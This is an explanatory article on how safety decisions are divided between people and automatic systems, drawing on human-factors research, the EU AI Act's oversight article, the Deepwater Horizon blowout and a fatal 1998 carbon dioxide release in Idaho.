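# Human or automatic safety decisions in industrial and transport systems with people inside

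## Who decides when people are inside: the basic choices

People inside aircraft, trains, ships, cars and industrial plants usually cannot leave quickly. When an engine fails or a tank overheats, either a person or an automatic controller decides what to do. Engineers call dividing such tasks between people and machines *function allocation*. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed people as better at noticing patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, repeating tasks and doing many things at once. One common approach to design was to give each task to whichever did it better.

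Inagaki (2003) objects in *Adaptive Automation* that whether the human or the machine does a task better can change from one minute to the next. An operator who does a task well when rested may do it badly after a long shift or with only two seconds to act. So a designer has to decide who does what and when.

*Occupants* means everyone inside the system whose safety is at stake, whether or not they operate it. On an aircraft, for example, both pilots and passengers are occupants.

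### Four steps, and who takes each

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides deciding into four jobs, which in plain words are sensing, diagnosing, choosing and acting. If an engine catches fire during take-off, detectors pick up the heat, and a person or a computer works out that the engine is burning. One of them then chooses between stopping on the runway and flying on, and a hand or a motor moves the throttles.

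A designer can automate any of these steps without automating the others, though the resulting division of work can be odd. Inagaki gives the example of a fire bell that stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after it passed its decision speed, because an earlier alarm could do more harm than good. The pilots still make the decision, but an automatic system determines what information they have when they make it.

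The acting step matters just as much. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard a ground-proximity alarm and immediately applied full thrust. They did not retract the speed brakes, the panels that slow an aircraft in descent, and the aircraft hit the ground. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

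In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of how much a machine does on its own. Up to level 5, the machine may propose an action but carries it out only if a person approves. These levels are *human-in-the-loop*, meaning that the protective action happens only if a person decides on it. At level 6 the machine acts unless someone vetoes the action within a limited time, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts and ignores people. In *supervised automation*, the machine acts while a person watches, with the duty and the means to step in. In a *fully automated* system, the machine acts and no person is expected to step in. The scale's higher levels do not correspond exactly to these two terms, because the difference between them depends partly on what the person's job requires.

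An *override* is a control that lets a person stop or reverse the machine's action. A *handover* is the moment when the machine returns control to a person. *Remote assistance* is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without driving it.

The standards body SAE International publishes the usual scale for automation in road vehicles. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, such as the mapped streets of one city, and must bring itself to a safe stop without help from anyone inside.

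### The expected-value test

A person or an automatic system can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to act. A *miss* is a failure to act against a real danger, and a *false action* is a protective action taken when there is no real danger. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false actions, so a designer usually cannot reduce both by adjusting sensitivity alone.

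Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a simple way to compare the two deciders, borrowed from the same decision theory that underlies signal detection. The designer estimates how often the person would miss and how often the person would act falsely, makes the same two estimates for the machine, and weighs them by what each error costs and by how likely a real failure is. Their criterion also has room for the benefits of correct decisions. If those count as zero, the comparison comes down to one formula:

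Expected loss = p·m·Cm + (1 − p)·f·Cf

p is the chance that the danger is real on a given occasion, m is the miss rate, f is the false-action rate, and Cm and Cf are the losses from a single miss and a single false action. The first half of the sum is the expected loss from missing real dangers, and the second half is the expected loss from acting when nothing was wrong.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the danger is real on one occasion in 1,000 (p = 0.001), a miss causes a loss of 100 and a false action causes a loss of 1. The person misses one real danger in five (m = 0.2) and acts needlessly on one safe occasion in 1,000 (f = 0.001). The machine misses one real danger in 100 (m = 0.01) but acts needlessly on one safe occasion in 100 (f = 0.01). The person's average loss per occasion is 0.001 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 1, or about 0.021. The machine's is 0.001 × 0.01 × 100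 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, which is roughly half as much.

A false action can itself hurt occupants, as when a train brakes hard for no reason and throws standing passengers to the floor. If we assign a false action a loss of 10, the person's loss rises to 0.030 and the machine's to 0.101.

| Invented figures, per 100,000 occasions | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 80 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
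| Real dangers missed | 20 | 1 |
| False actions | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Expected loss per occasion if a false action costs 1 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Expected loss per occasion if a false action costs 10 | 0.030 | 0.101 |

With the other figures unchanged, the person becomes the better choice once the loss from a false action reaches a little over 2. The same happens if that loss stays at 1 but the danger is real less than about once in 2,100 occasions, because the needless actions then outweigh the few emergencies that the machine catches. The case for a plant's automatic protection therefore weakens as the plant grows safer for other reasons, unless the false-action rate falls too.

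The test is only as reliable as its inputs, and for rare events nobody has a long record to estimate m and f from. Expected value is only one criterion (Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others), and a regulator may reasonably think one catastrophe is worse than thousands of nuisances that add up to the same total loss.

### Why people come to distrust the machine, or trust it too much

Over the 100,000 occasions in the table, the machine acts about 1,100 times, and in about 1,000 of those cases nothing is wrong. Roughly ten in eleven of its actions are therefore false. Because 999 occasions in 1,000 are harmless, even a 1 per cent false-action rate produces many false actions.

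*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. *Overtrust* is relying on it too much, and *undertrust* too little. Crews are likely to undertrust the machine in the invented example, and a crew that has seen it act needlessly ten times may switch it off. Yet as long as a false action does 1 unit of harm, the machine still decides better than the crew, so switching it off makes them less safe. To be calibrated, the crew would have to expect almost every action to be needless and still let the machine act, which is hard for people who have to live with the results.

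Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an automated aid's failures affect its users more strongly than its successes do. People also need to understand roughly what triggers the machine. Inagaki describes an operator who believes that one condition holds when a slightly different one does. The machine follows its own rule, and the baffled operator loses trust in it even though nothing has malfunctioned.

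The harm from overtrust is harder to notice. The formula compares a person with a machine as if they worked separately, but in supervised automation the person's job is to catch the machine's errors. This would protect people very well if the two erred independently. Manzey and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When valves leaked or jammed, the students had to find the fault and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked unaided. Three other groups had a computer aid that named the fault and, depending on the group, also proposed or carried out the remedy. The experimenters told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check it.

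While the aid was right, the aided groups diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group. The aid then misdiagnosed one fault, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aided students were therefore wrong about six times as often as those working alone, so multiplying the machine's error rate by that of a person working alone would badly understate how often both fail together.

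Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so laziness does not explain much of this. They had looked at the contradiction without taking it in, and had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

The direction of the effect seems solid, but it is hard to say how large it would be in a real control room. The participants were students with a day's training, and each was given one wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier studies with a similar task, in which 21 to 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people whose training had included a failure of the aid relied on it less blindly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, say that in their experience human factors models have been of little use in predicting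 how operators will perform.

### Time to decide

The formula also assumes a single miss rate for the person, however much time there is. Inagaki's example of the rejected take-off shows how time pressure affects that rate. Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above it, too little runway remains, so the pilot should fly on and come back to land. The rule is simple, but the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may also be false, or a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure.

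Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an engine-failure alert, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should have the decision throughout the take-off run. The pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

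In experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between pilot and computer than when the pilot stayed in charge and only the display was improved. The improved display showed "Go" or "Abort", so the pilot did not have to interpret "Engine failure". Inagaki accepts that a pilot who always has the final say needs such a display.

This counts against the principle, widely supported in aviation, that the human must always have final authority. Its defenders reasonably point out that computers fail too, and that watching them for bad decisions gives a person extra work. Inagaki is not arguing for full automation, but he thinks nobody should assume, without calculation, that the same side should have final authority at every moment.

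### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Time pressure would matter less if the person who steps in were always fresh and skilled, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to produce the opposite. Bainbridge was a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and want to remove them. Designers make errors too, and these become a major source of operating trouble. They also still leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little thought behind it, including the hardest one, taking over when the automation cannot cope.

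Manual skill fades without practice. Bainbridge points to studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while novices overshot and oscillated around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and will take over when the process is misbehaving and calls for more skill than usual. The crash of Air France 447 in 2009 is a common example. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve well only what they use often. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who, unlike the first to monitor an automated plant, will not have learned the process by running it by hand.

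The person taking over also lacks a current understanding of the process. Operators who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone just called in by an alarm has to act with far less information.

Monitoring is no easier than taking over. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it decides better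 and faster than the operator, who then cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

She recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. That does not work for an aircraft in flight, which a person or an automatic system must keep stable. Where a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

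The paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence is mixed in places. One study that Bainbridge cites found that people controlled a simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She also acknowledges that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. It follows, in what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

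In the expected-value test, her argument means that the person's miss rate, m, depends on how much of the work the machine already does. If a designer measures m while operators still run the plant by hand, and then automates most of the work, that value will be wrong for the person left on standby.

### Who takes the blame

The formula adds up costs, including blame, regardless of who bears them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the occupants. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the controls takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

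In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) examined 37 accidents in aviation, other transport, process control and medicine, and concluded that the problem in almost every case was poor design of the combined human-machine system. In one case, a patient died of a morphine overdose from an infusion pump that nurses had complained was hard to program. The manufacturer told a reporter that the pump had no design flaws and was safe "if used as directed", and the lawsuits targeted the nurse and the hospital. Sheridan and Nadler call this a typical response, which blames the error on "bad apple" users.

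An override can make this worse, because there was always something the person could have done, and either using it or not using it can look like negligence afterwards. Sheridan and Nadler, adapting lessons from the human factors researcher Asaf Degani, note that people have caused disasters by switching automation off in an emergency and then flying or steering badly, and also by leaving it on when it could not handle the situation.

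### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have nonetheless tended to want a person who can step in, and the fullest version of this demand is Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

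Bainbridge's objections apply to much of this. A stop button helps only if the system can stop safely, as a chemical plant may be able to but an airliner at cruising height cannot. Bainbridge also thought it humanly impossible to monitor for rare anomalies. Awareness may not prevent errors either, since 18 of 42 students in Manzey's experiment followed the aid into error despite an explicit warning to check it. *Article 14* leaves some room by asking for oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

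Companies do not yet have to comply with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (Annex I).

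Even then, Article 14 will not directly bind most vehicles. Rail, marine equipment and motor vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, not including Article 14. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery there as well. Lawmakers plan for each sector's own rules to adopt equivalent requirements. The Commission must ensure that these apply to machinery by 2 August 2028. In civil aviation, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components.

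## Deepwater Horizon: alarms and disconnection left to the crew

On the night of 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Of the 126 people on board, 11 died. The rig burned for a day and a half, then sank, and the well leaked for 87 days. The rig had systems that could warn everyone on board or disconnect it from the well, but most of them worked only if a person decided to use them.

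The rig floated about 40 miles off Louisiana in some 5,000 feet of water. BP leased the site and directed the work, Transocean owned and ran the rig, and Halliburton cemented the well. A pipe called the riser connected the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close the well. Computer-controlled thrusters held the rig in position above the well.

Two official documents reconstruct the night in detail: the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the civil ruling on who was at fault.

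### The three systems

| System | What it does | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| General alarm | Sounds throughout the rig and sends people to their emergency stations | A person on watch; or automatically, if another alarm (such as a gas alarm) goes unacknowledged for two minutes |
| Emergency disconnect | Closes the well and releases the riser from the lower blowout preventer, so that the rig can move away | A person only, by pressing at most two buttons on the bridge, in the drill shack or in the engine control room |
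| "Deadman" function | Closes the well | Automatic, when the blowout preventer loses power, communication and hydraulic supply from the rig |

The disconnect and the deadman both close the well with the *blind shear rams*, two opposing blades that meet in the middle of the well. They were the only part of this blowout preventer that could both cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. A related automatic function, autoshear, closes the same blades if the upper part of the blowout preventer comes away from the lower part.

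Gas detectors around the rig reported to a panel on the bridge. The rig's procedures required the officer on watch there to sound the general alarm once two or more detectors had gone off.

### The last minutes before the explosion

That day the crew was closing the well so that BP could return to it later. They lowered the pressure inside it to check that nothing would flow in, got abnormal readings, and wrongly concluded that the well had passed. At 8 p.m. they began replacing the heavy drilling mud, whose weight helped hold back the oil and gas, with seawater. Between 9:01 and 9:17 the pressure readings were abnormal several times, and in the District Court's view the drill crew should have shut the well at 9:31. When they did start closing valves, the first one leaked. The next set closed at about 9:47, and the crew probably thought they had succeeded, but gas was already in the riser,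 above the valves.

The drill crew also sent the flow into a small vessel that separates gas from mud instead of through the wide pipes that lead overboard, and the flow overwhelmed the vessel. One of BP's expert witnesses argued that the equipment should have switched to the overboard pipes automatically once the pressure in the vessel rose too high. The court agreed. Such technology had been available since before 1999 at a reasonable cost.

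According to the court, the bridge crew felt the rig jolt sometime between 9:41 and 9:46. Captain Curt Kuchta opened a door and saw mud falling on the supply boat alongside. Someone rang the bridge from the drill floor, reported a well control problem and hung up. At about 9:46 there was a loud hiss. Within seconds a gas alarm went off for the room where the crew filtered the mud, and many more alarms followed. An officer rang that room and let the phone ring seven times. A second call came from the drill floor at 9:47 or 9:48. The first explosion came at 9:49, and a larger one then cut the power.

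The events are closer together in the Coast Guard's version. It puts the jolt at about 9:50, shortly before the first explosion, and the unanswered phone call after it. Witnesses disagreed about the times, and the court admitted that it could not establish an exact timeline. By the court's account, the bridge had two or three minutes between the first gas alarm and the explosion, and by the Coast Guard's it probably had less.

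The junior officer on watch sounded the general alarm only after the explosion. She told investigators, "It was a lot to take in. There was a lot going on." The automatic fallback started only if an alarm went unacknowledged for two minutes, and the bridge crew was acknowledging the alarms. Someone too busy to sound the general alarm may still have time to press "acknowledge", so the fallback was of little use when the crew most needed it.

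### Why the captain did not disconnect

After the explosion, the supervisor responsible for the blowout preventer came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting. "No, calm down," the captain replied. "We're not EDSing." (EDS is the emergency disconnect sequence.) BP's well-site leader, its representative on the rig, told the supervisor that the drill crew had shut the well. The supervisor pressed the button anyway, now with the well-site leader's agreement. The panel lit up as if the sequence had worked, but the explosion and fire had already destroyed the cables and hydraulic lines to the seabed. About five minutes later the offshore installation manager, who ran the rig while it was connected to a well, reached the bridge, and the captain asked him for permission to disconnect.

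The District Court found that a properly trained captain would have disconnected at 9:47 or 9:48, if not as soon as the gas alarms sounded. It rejected Transocean's explanation that the rig's captain was still trying to reach the drill floor, and found that he did not think he had the authority to disconnect. Transocean put the installation manager in charge while the rig was drilling and the captain in charge in an emergency, but did not make clear what counted as an emergency. A letter the company sent the captain in August 2009 specifically excluded well control operations. The Coast Guard attributed the divided command partly to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig.

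Pressing the button too early can also do harm. Transocean's expert called disconnection a last resort because it could interfere with whatever the drill crew was doing to close the well. If a thick joint in the drill pipe lay between the blades, they might not cut through it, and the well would then flow into the sea. In the expected-value test, a needless disconnection would do serious harm and a missed one would do even more. That is a reasonable argument for giving the decision to a person, provided that the person knows it is theirs to make.

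### What the delay cost

The District Court found that disconnecting at 9:47 or 9:48 would have sealed the well and let the rig drift away. It would not have prevented the explosions, because the gas already in the riser would still have come up, but it might have made them weaker. Firefighters could probably have put out the fire once the well stopped feeding it.

The court found no proof that the delay in sounding the general alarm had hurt anyone. The Coast Guard lists where the 11 dead were last seen: four on the drill floor, four in the mud pump room, two in the room with the first gas alarm and one at a crane. The men on the drill floor already knew about the blowout. An earlier alarm might have helped some of the others, but it is hard to say how many could have got clear in two minutes.

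Some places indoors were also unsafe. One survivor remembered an announcement telling people to go to their secondary stations and stay inside. The galley was one of those stations, and a crane operator who went there found that it had collapsed. Several of the injured had been in or near the galley when the rig exploded, so an alarm two minutes earlier could have sent some people towards the blast.

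The bridge crew also had to decide whether to stop the engines. Gas detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes raised an alarm but did not shut anything down, and the junior officer knew of no procedure that called for stopping the engines. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the engine-room explosion. The court accepted the manual arrangement because the engines also powered the thrusters, and without the thrusters the rig could have drifted and damaged the riser.

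### The inhibited alarms

Three months after the accident, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that the crew kept part of the alarm system "inhibited". An inhibited detector still reported to the control panel but did not set off an alarm across the rig. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams had discovered this about a year earlier and was told managers did not want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. He said he complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion. In WBUR's *Worker* (2010), he said a fully working system would probably have sounded before the rig exploded.

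The shipping news site gCaptain defended the practice in *Critical Alarms*, which disputes that the reason was to let the crew sleep. It argues that the rig did not need the automatic responses because two people were on watch on the bridge and others were monitoring alarms in the engine control room and on the drill floor. It adds that avoiding a "cry wolf" situation would have been justification enough. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* says crews tend to inhibit detectors in places such as welding shops, which are often smoky, and cabins, where steam from a shower can set off a smoke detector.

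There is a good safety argument for this. A needless muster at night leaves people tired the next day, and this accident began with people misreading a pressure test and then missing warning signs on their gauges. Each false alarm also makes the next one easier to ignore. Designers of automatic ground avoidance for fighter aircraft have faced the same problem, because pilots lose patience with needless activations.

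The Coast Guard reports that the crew also inhibited some gas detectors, though showers setting off the cabin detectors was no reason to do so. Crews seem to have got used to working around protective systems. An automatic cut-out was meant to cut power to the blowout preventer's control panel if gas could get in. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had been in bypass for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. An audit in September 2009 found that the fire and gas panel in the drill shack had so many faults that it did not work, and that the drillers on duty had not noticed.

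The inhibited detectors probably did not determine what happened on 20 April, because plenty of gas alarms did reach the bridge. The failure came at the next step, which depended on a person. The officer was supposed to sound the alarm if two detectors went off, a rule that a computer could have applied at once. A person, unlike the rule, can check whether the gas is real. The bridge crew tried to do this by camera and telephone, which took time they did not have.

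As a middle course, the rig could have sounded the alarm automatically when two gas detectors near the drilling equipment went off, unless someone deliberately cancelled it within, say, 30 seconds. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The rig's own fallback was similar, except that acknowledging an alarm counted as a veto. With a 30-second delay, some needless alarms would still have sounded at night, but far fewer than if any single detector could wake the crew.

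### Why the deadman function did not save the rig

Within a few minutes of the explosion, the blowout preventer had lost power, communication and hydraulic supply, so the deadman should have closed the well. The blowout preventer had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, and either could close the well alone. In each pod, a battery sends current to a valve, which opens and lets hydraulic fluid force the blades together.

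According to the District Court, both pods failed because of poor maintenance. The blue pod's 27-volt battery was too weak to open the pod's valve. Transocean's policy was to change the batteries every year, but nobody had changed this one since November 2007. In the yellow pod, someone had wired one of the valve's two coils backwards, so the coils pulled against each other and the valve stayed shut. A simple voltage test would have revealed the weak battery, and the standard valve test would have revealed the wiring error. A senior Transocean supervisor said that nobody had tested the deadman function in eight years.

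The court concluded that the blades did not move until 7:48 a.m. on 22 April, when a remotely operated underwater vehicle cut a pin to trigger autoshear. By then the drill pipe lay against the side of the well, partly beyond the ends of the blades, so they could not cut through it. The well was 18¾ inches across, and the blades were only 17⅞ and 15¼ inches wide. The court thought that the pipe was probably still centred on the night of the explosion, and that a working deadman would have sealed the well.

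The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, came to a different conclusion in 2014. It says that the blades probably did close on the night of the accident, and that the pipe had already buckled. When the drill crew closed the valves around the pipe, the pressure inside it rose far above the pressure outside. A pipe in this state can bow sideways as if something were pushing on its ends, which engineers call effective compression. According to the CSB, this bent the pipe out of the blades' effective reach. ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon* reports that the blades therefore punctured the pipe without sealing it, and that far more oil and gas escaped.

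The Board also found more faults than the court did. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill* counts two cases of miswiring and two of battery failure. According to the Board, the yellow pod still worked because two potentially serious faults cancelled out: a dead battery had disabled one of the two opposing coils, leaving the other free to open the valve.

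Investigators agree that an off-centre pipe stopped the blades from sealing the well. Det Norske Veritas's forensic examination reached this conclusion in 2011, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP* reports. Investigators disagree about when the blades closed and what moved the pipe. The Board had test data that earlier investigators lacked, and it published after the court had finished hearing this evidence in April 2013. But most of the experts at the trial thought that the maintenance faults had stopped the blades from closing that night. If the court is right, a fresh battery would have stopped the spill. If the Board is right, the last automatic defence worked as designed but still failed to seal the well, because the crew's attempt to close the well had moved the pipe out of its reach.

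On either account, the deadman could not have prevented the first explosion, because it was designed to respond to losing the rig and the explosion triggered it. Sealing the well at that point could have cut off the fire's fuel and kept the oil out of the sea.

### Who was held responsible

The District Court assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. It called BP's conduct reckless and the other two companies' negligent. Transocean's 30 per cent covered the drill crew's mistakes, the captain's delay and the badly maintained blowout preventer. The court explained that BP had time to consider its bad decisions, while Transocean's people had to react within minutes to a disaster BP had set in motion. It blamed the captain's hesitation on Transocean's confusing chain of command and inadequate training. President Obama's National Commission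 on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling similarly blamed "an overall failure of management".

BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of felony manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal fines and other penalties. In November 2012 prosecutors also charged its two well-site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, over the misread pressure test. Each faced 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter, 11 counts under an old law on deaths caused by ships' officers, and one pollution charge. Judges threw out the ships' officers counts because the law did not cover well-site leaders, and in December 2015 prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter counts. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution charge, a misdemeanour, and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge in February 2016.

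The two men only partly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. They were the most junior BP decision-makers involved, and managers on shore had made many of the risky choices. But they had real authority over the pressure test, and the court found that Vidrine had discussed the odd readings with an engineer in Houston and still let the work continue.

### What must be automatic now

In October 2010, US regulators began requiring deadman and autoshear systems on rigs that hold position with thrusters. The Well Control Rule, which the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued in 2016 and has since amended, keeps that requirement. Each emergency function must now close at least two sets of shear rams, one after the other, so that a thick pipe joint blocking one set does not stop both from working. Drillers must also test the deadman on the seabed when they first install the blowout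 preventer on a well.

The same rule requires these rigs to have an emergency disconnect, but defines it as something a person activates. In 2011, the Coast Guard recommended that the international code for drilling rigs specify which shutdowns should happen automatically when detectors find gas, and which a person should order. The code's 2009 edition said only that rigs like Deepwater Horizon might give "special consideration" to shutting down equipment selectively, and the Coast Guard could not tell what that meant.

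## Fire gas and ship engines: automatic protection that can endanger the people inside

On Deepwater Horizon, a person had to start most protective actions. Many other industrial and marine systems act automatically, and some are designed mainly to protect equipment. Gas systems smother fires in electrical rooms, and automatic shutdowns stop an engine before it is wrecked. When one of these systems acts at the wrong moment, it usually harms the people inside rather than the equipment.

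### How carbon dioxide puts out a fire

A *total flooding* system stores carbon dioxide under pressure and, when it detects a fire, fills the whole room through nozzles in the ceiling. The gas displaces air until too little oxygen remains for anything to burn. It suits rooms full of switchgear because it does not conduct electricity and leaves no residue.

People need that oxygen too, and carbon dioxide is also toxic. A person breathing air with about 10 per cent of it can pass out within minutes. A flooding system needs at least 30 per cent, which is lethal, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998). The report investigates an accidental release at a national laboratory in Idaho, where the concentration reached about 50 per cent and oxygen fell from the usual 21 per cent to about 10.5. Under those conditions people vomit, convulse, lose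 consciousness and die within minutes.

A correct discharge is therefore as dangerous as a false one to anybody still in the room, so better fire detection alone cannot solve the problem. Either people have to get out before the gas is released, or something has to hold the gas back while they are inside.

### Five safeguards

Designers can put five safeguards between a fire detector and the people in the room, but Building 648 at the Idaho laboratory had only some of them.

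| Safeguard | How it protects people | Building 648 in July 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | The system releases gas only if two detectors agree | Any one of the heat detectors could start a release |
| Warning alarm | Tells people to leave before the gas arrives | Sounded only if the alarm panel recognised a fire signal |
| Time delay | Holds the gas back while they leave | 30 seconds in software, then 25 seconds in a mechanical device |
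| Manual hold | Lets someone pause the countdown | None; nobody could stop a discharge once it had begun |
| Lock-out valve | Physically blocks the gas pipe while people work inside | None |

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false releases but increases missed fires. Suppose, with invented figures, that each detector misses one fire in 50 and trips falsely on one day in 1,000. If the detectors err independently, false releases fall to one day in a million, while missed fires rise to about one in 25. That is usually worthwhile when a false release can kill. But detectors often err together. In 1978 a steam leak set off the laboratory's carbon dioxide system, and steam can heat two detectors at once.

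The alarm and the delay only work together. A hold button lets someone stop the countdown if there is no fire or a colleague is still inside. But if the button is in the protected room, the person pressing it has to stay where the gas is about to be released.

A closed and padlocked valve stops any release of gas, whether from a real fire signal, an electrical fault or somebody pulling the wrong lever. It also leaves the room without automatic protection, but the people working there can notice a fire themselves. The bigger risk is that somebody forgets to reopen the valve afterwards, so the Department of Energy's investigators wanted the system's electronics to monitor the lock.

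### The release in Idaho

Thirteen workers were in Building 648 on the evening of 28 July 1998 to cut the power before maintenance on its high-voltage switchgear. The building had once served a test reactor that the laboratory took out of use in 1982. A shed alongside held about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 55 cylinders.

At the briefing that afternoon, an operator asked whether the crew should remove the electric control heads, the devices that open the cylinders. A 1982 laboratory procedure required their removal, and crews had locked out the system for maintenance in February and May 1998. The operator was told that disabling the release at the alarm panel would prevent any discharge.

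Shortly after 6 p.m. the workers began opening eight circuit breakers, about ten seconds apart. Seconds after they opened the last one, they heard a hiss, and the room turned white. Eight people groped their way out, most of them towards the daylight at an open door. Five collapsed inside, including a man who had put his arm through a wired-glass window because he could not find the exit.

Investigators repeated the steps two and a half weeks later with the gas disconnected. When they opened one breaker, the alarm panel shut down for a moment and sent current to both control heads, without sounding an alarm or recording anything. The panel's manufacturer, Notifier, told them that a loss of mains power could disturb the processor and switch on its outputs. Notifier had apparently never told the laboratory this. The crew had disabled the release in software that ran on the same electronics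 that malfunctioned.

The mechanical delay probably worked. The breaker that triggered the release came earlier in the sequence, so the gas seems to have been on its way for about 25 seconds while the crew went on opening breakers. They had no warning because the only alarm depended on the panel detecting a fire. A pressure switch on the gas pipe would have set off an alarm whatever the cause of the release. The original designers had planned such switches, but someone deleted them from the drawings in 1971, and the laboratory's contractor left them out again when modernising the system in 1997. The investigators thought the warning would presumably have let everyone escape unhurt.

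The rescue went badly for similar reasons. The laboratory had moved its breathing sets out of the building in 1993, partly to save money. A van carrying some of the sets was stuck behind an electric door that the same maintenance job had left without power. Colleagues went in without equipment, holding their breath, and brought out three of the five.

One electrician died. Fifteen people, including him and two security officers, received medical treatment or a check-up, and three of the survivors stayed in hospital. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory lists one death and three injuries, and calls the activation "unexplained". The Department's investigators had reproduced the fault but had not established exactly how it happened.

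The investigators' report does not assign liability. It mostly criticises the contractor that ran the site, Lockheed Martin Idaho Technologies, and the Department's Idaho office. The investigators thought that a physical lock-out alone could have prevented the accident, and that the planners had relied too heavily on the alarm and the software. They also asked whether the laboratory still needed the system. The reactor had closed, which presumably made a missed fire less serious, but a false release could still kill everyone in the room.

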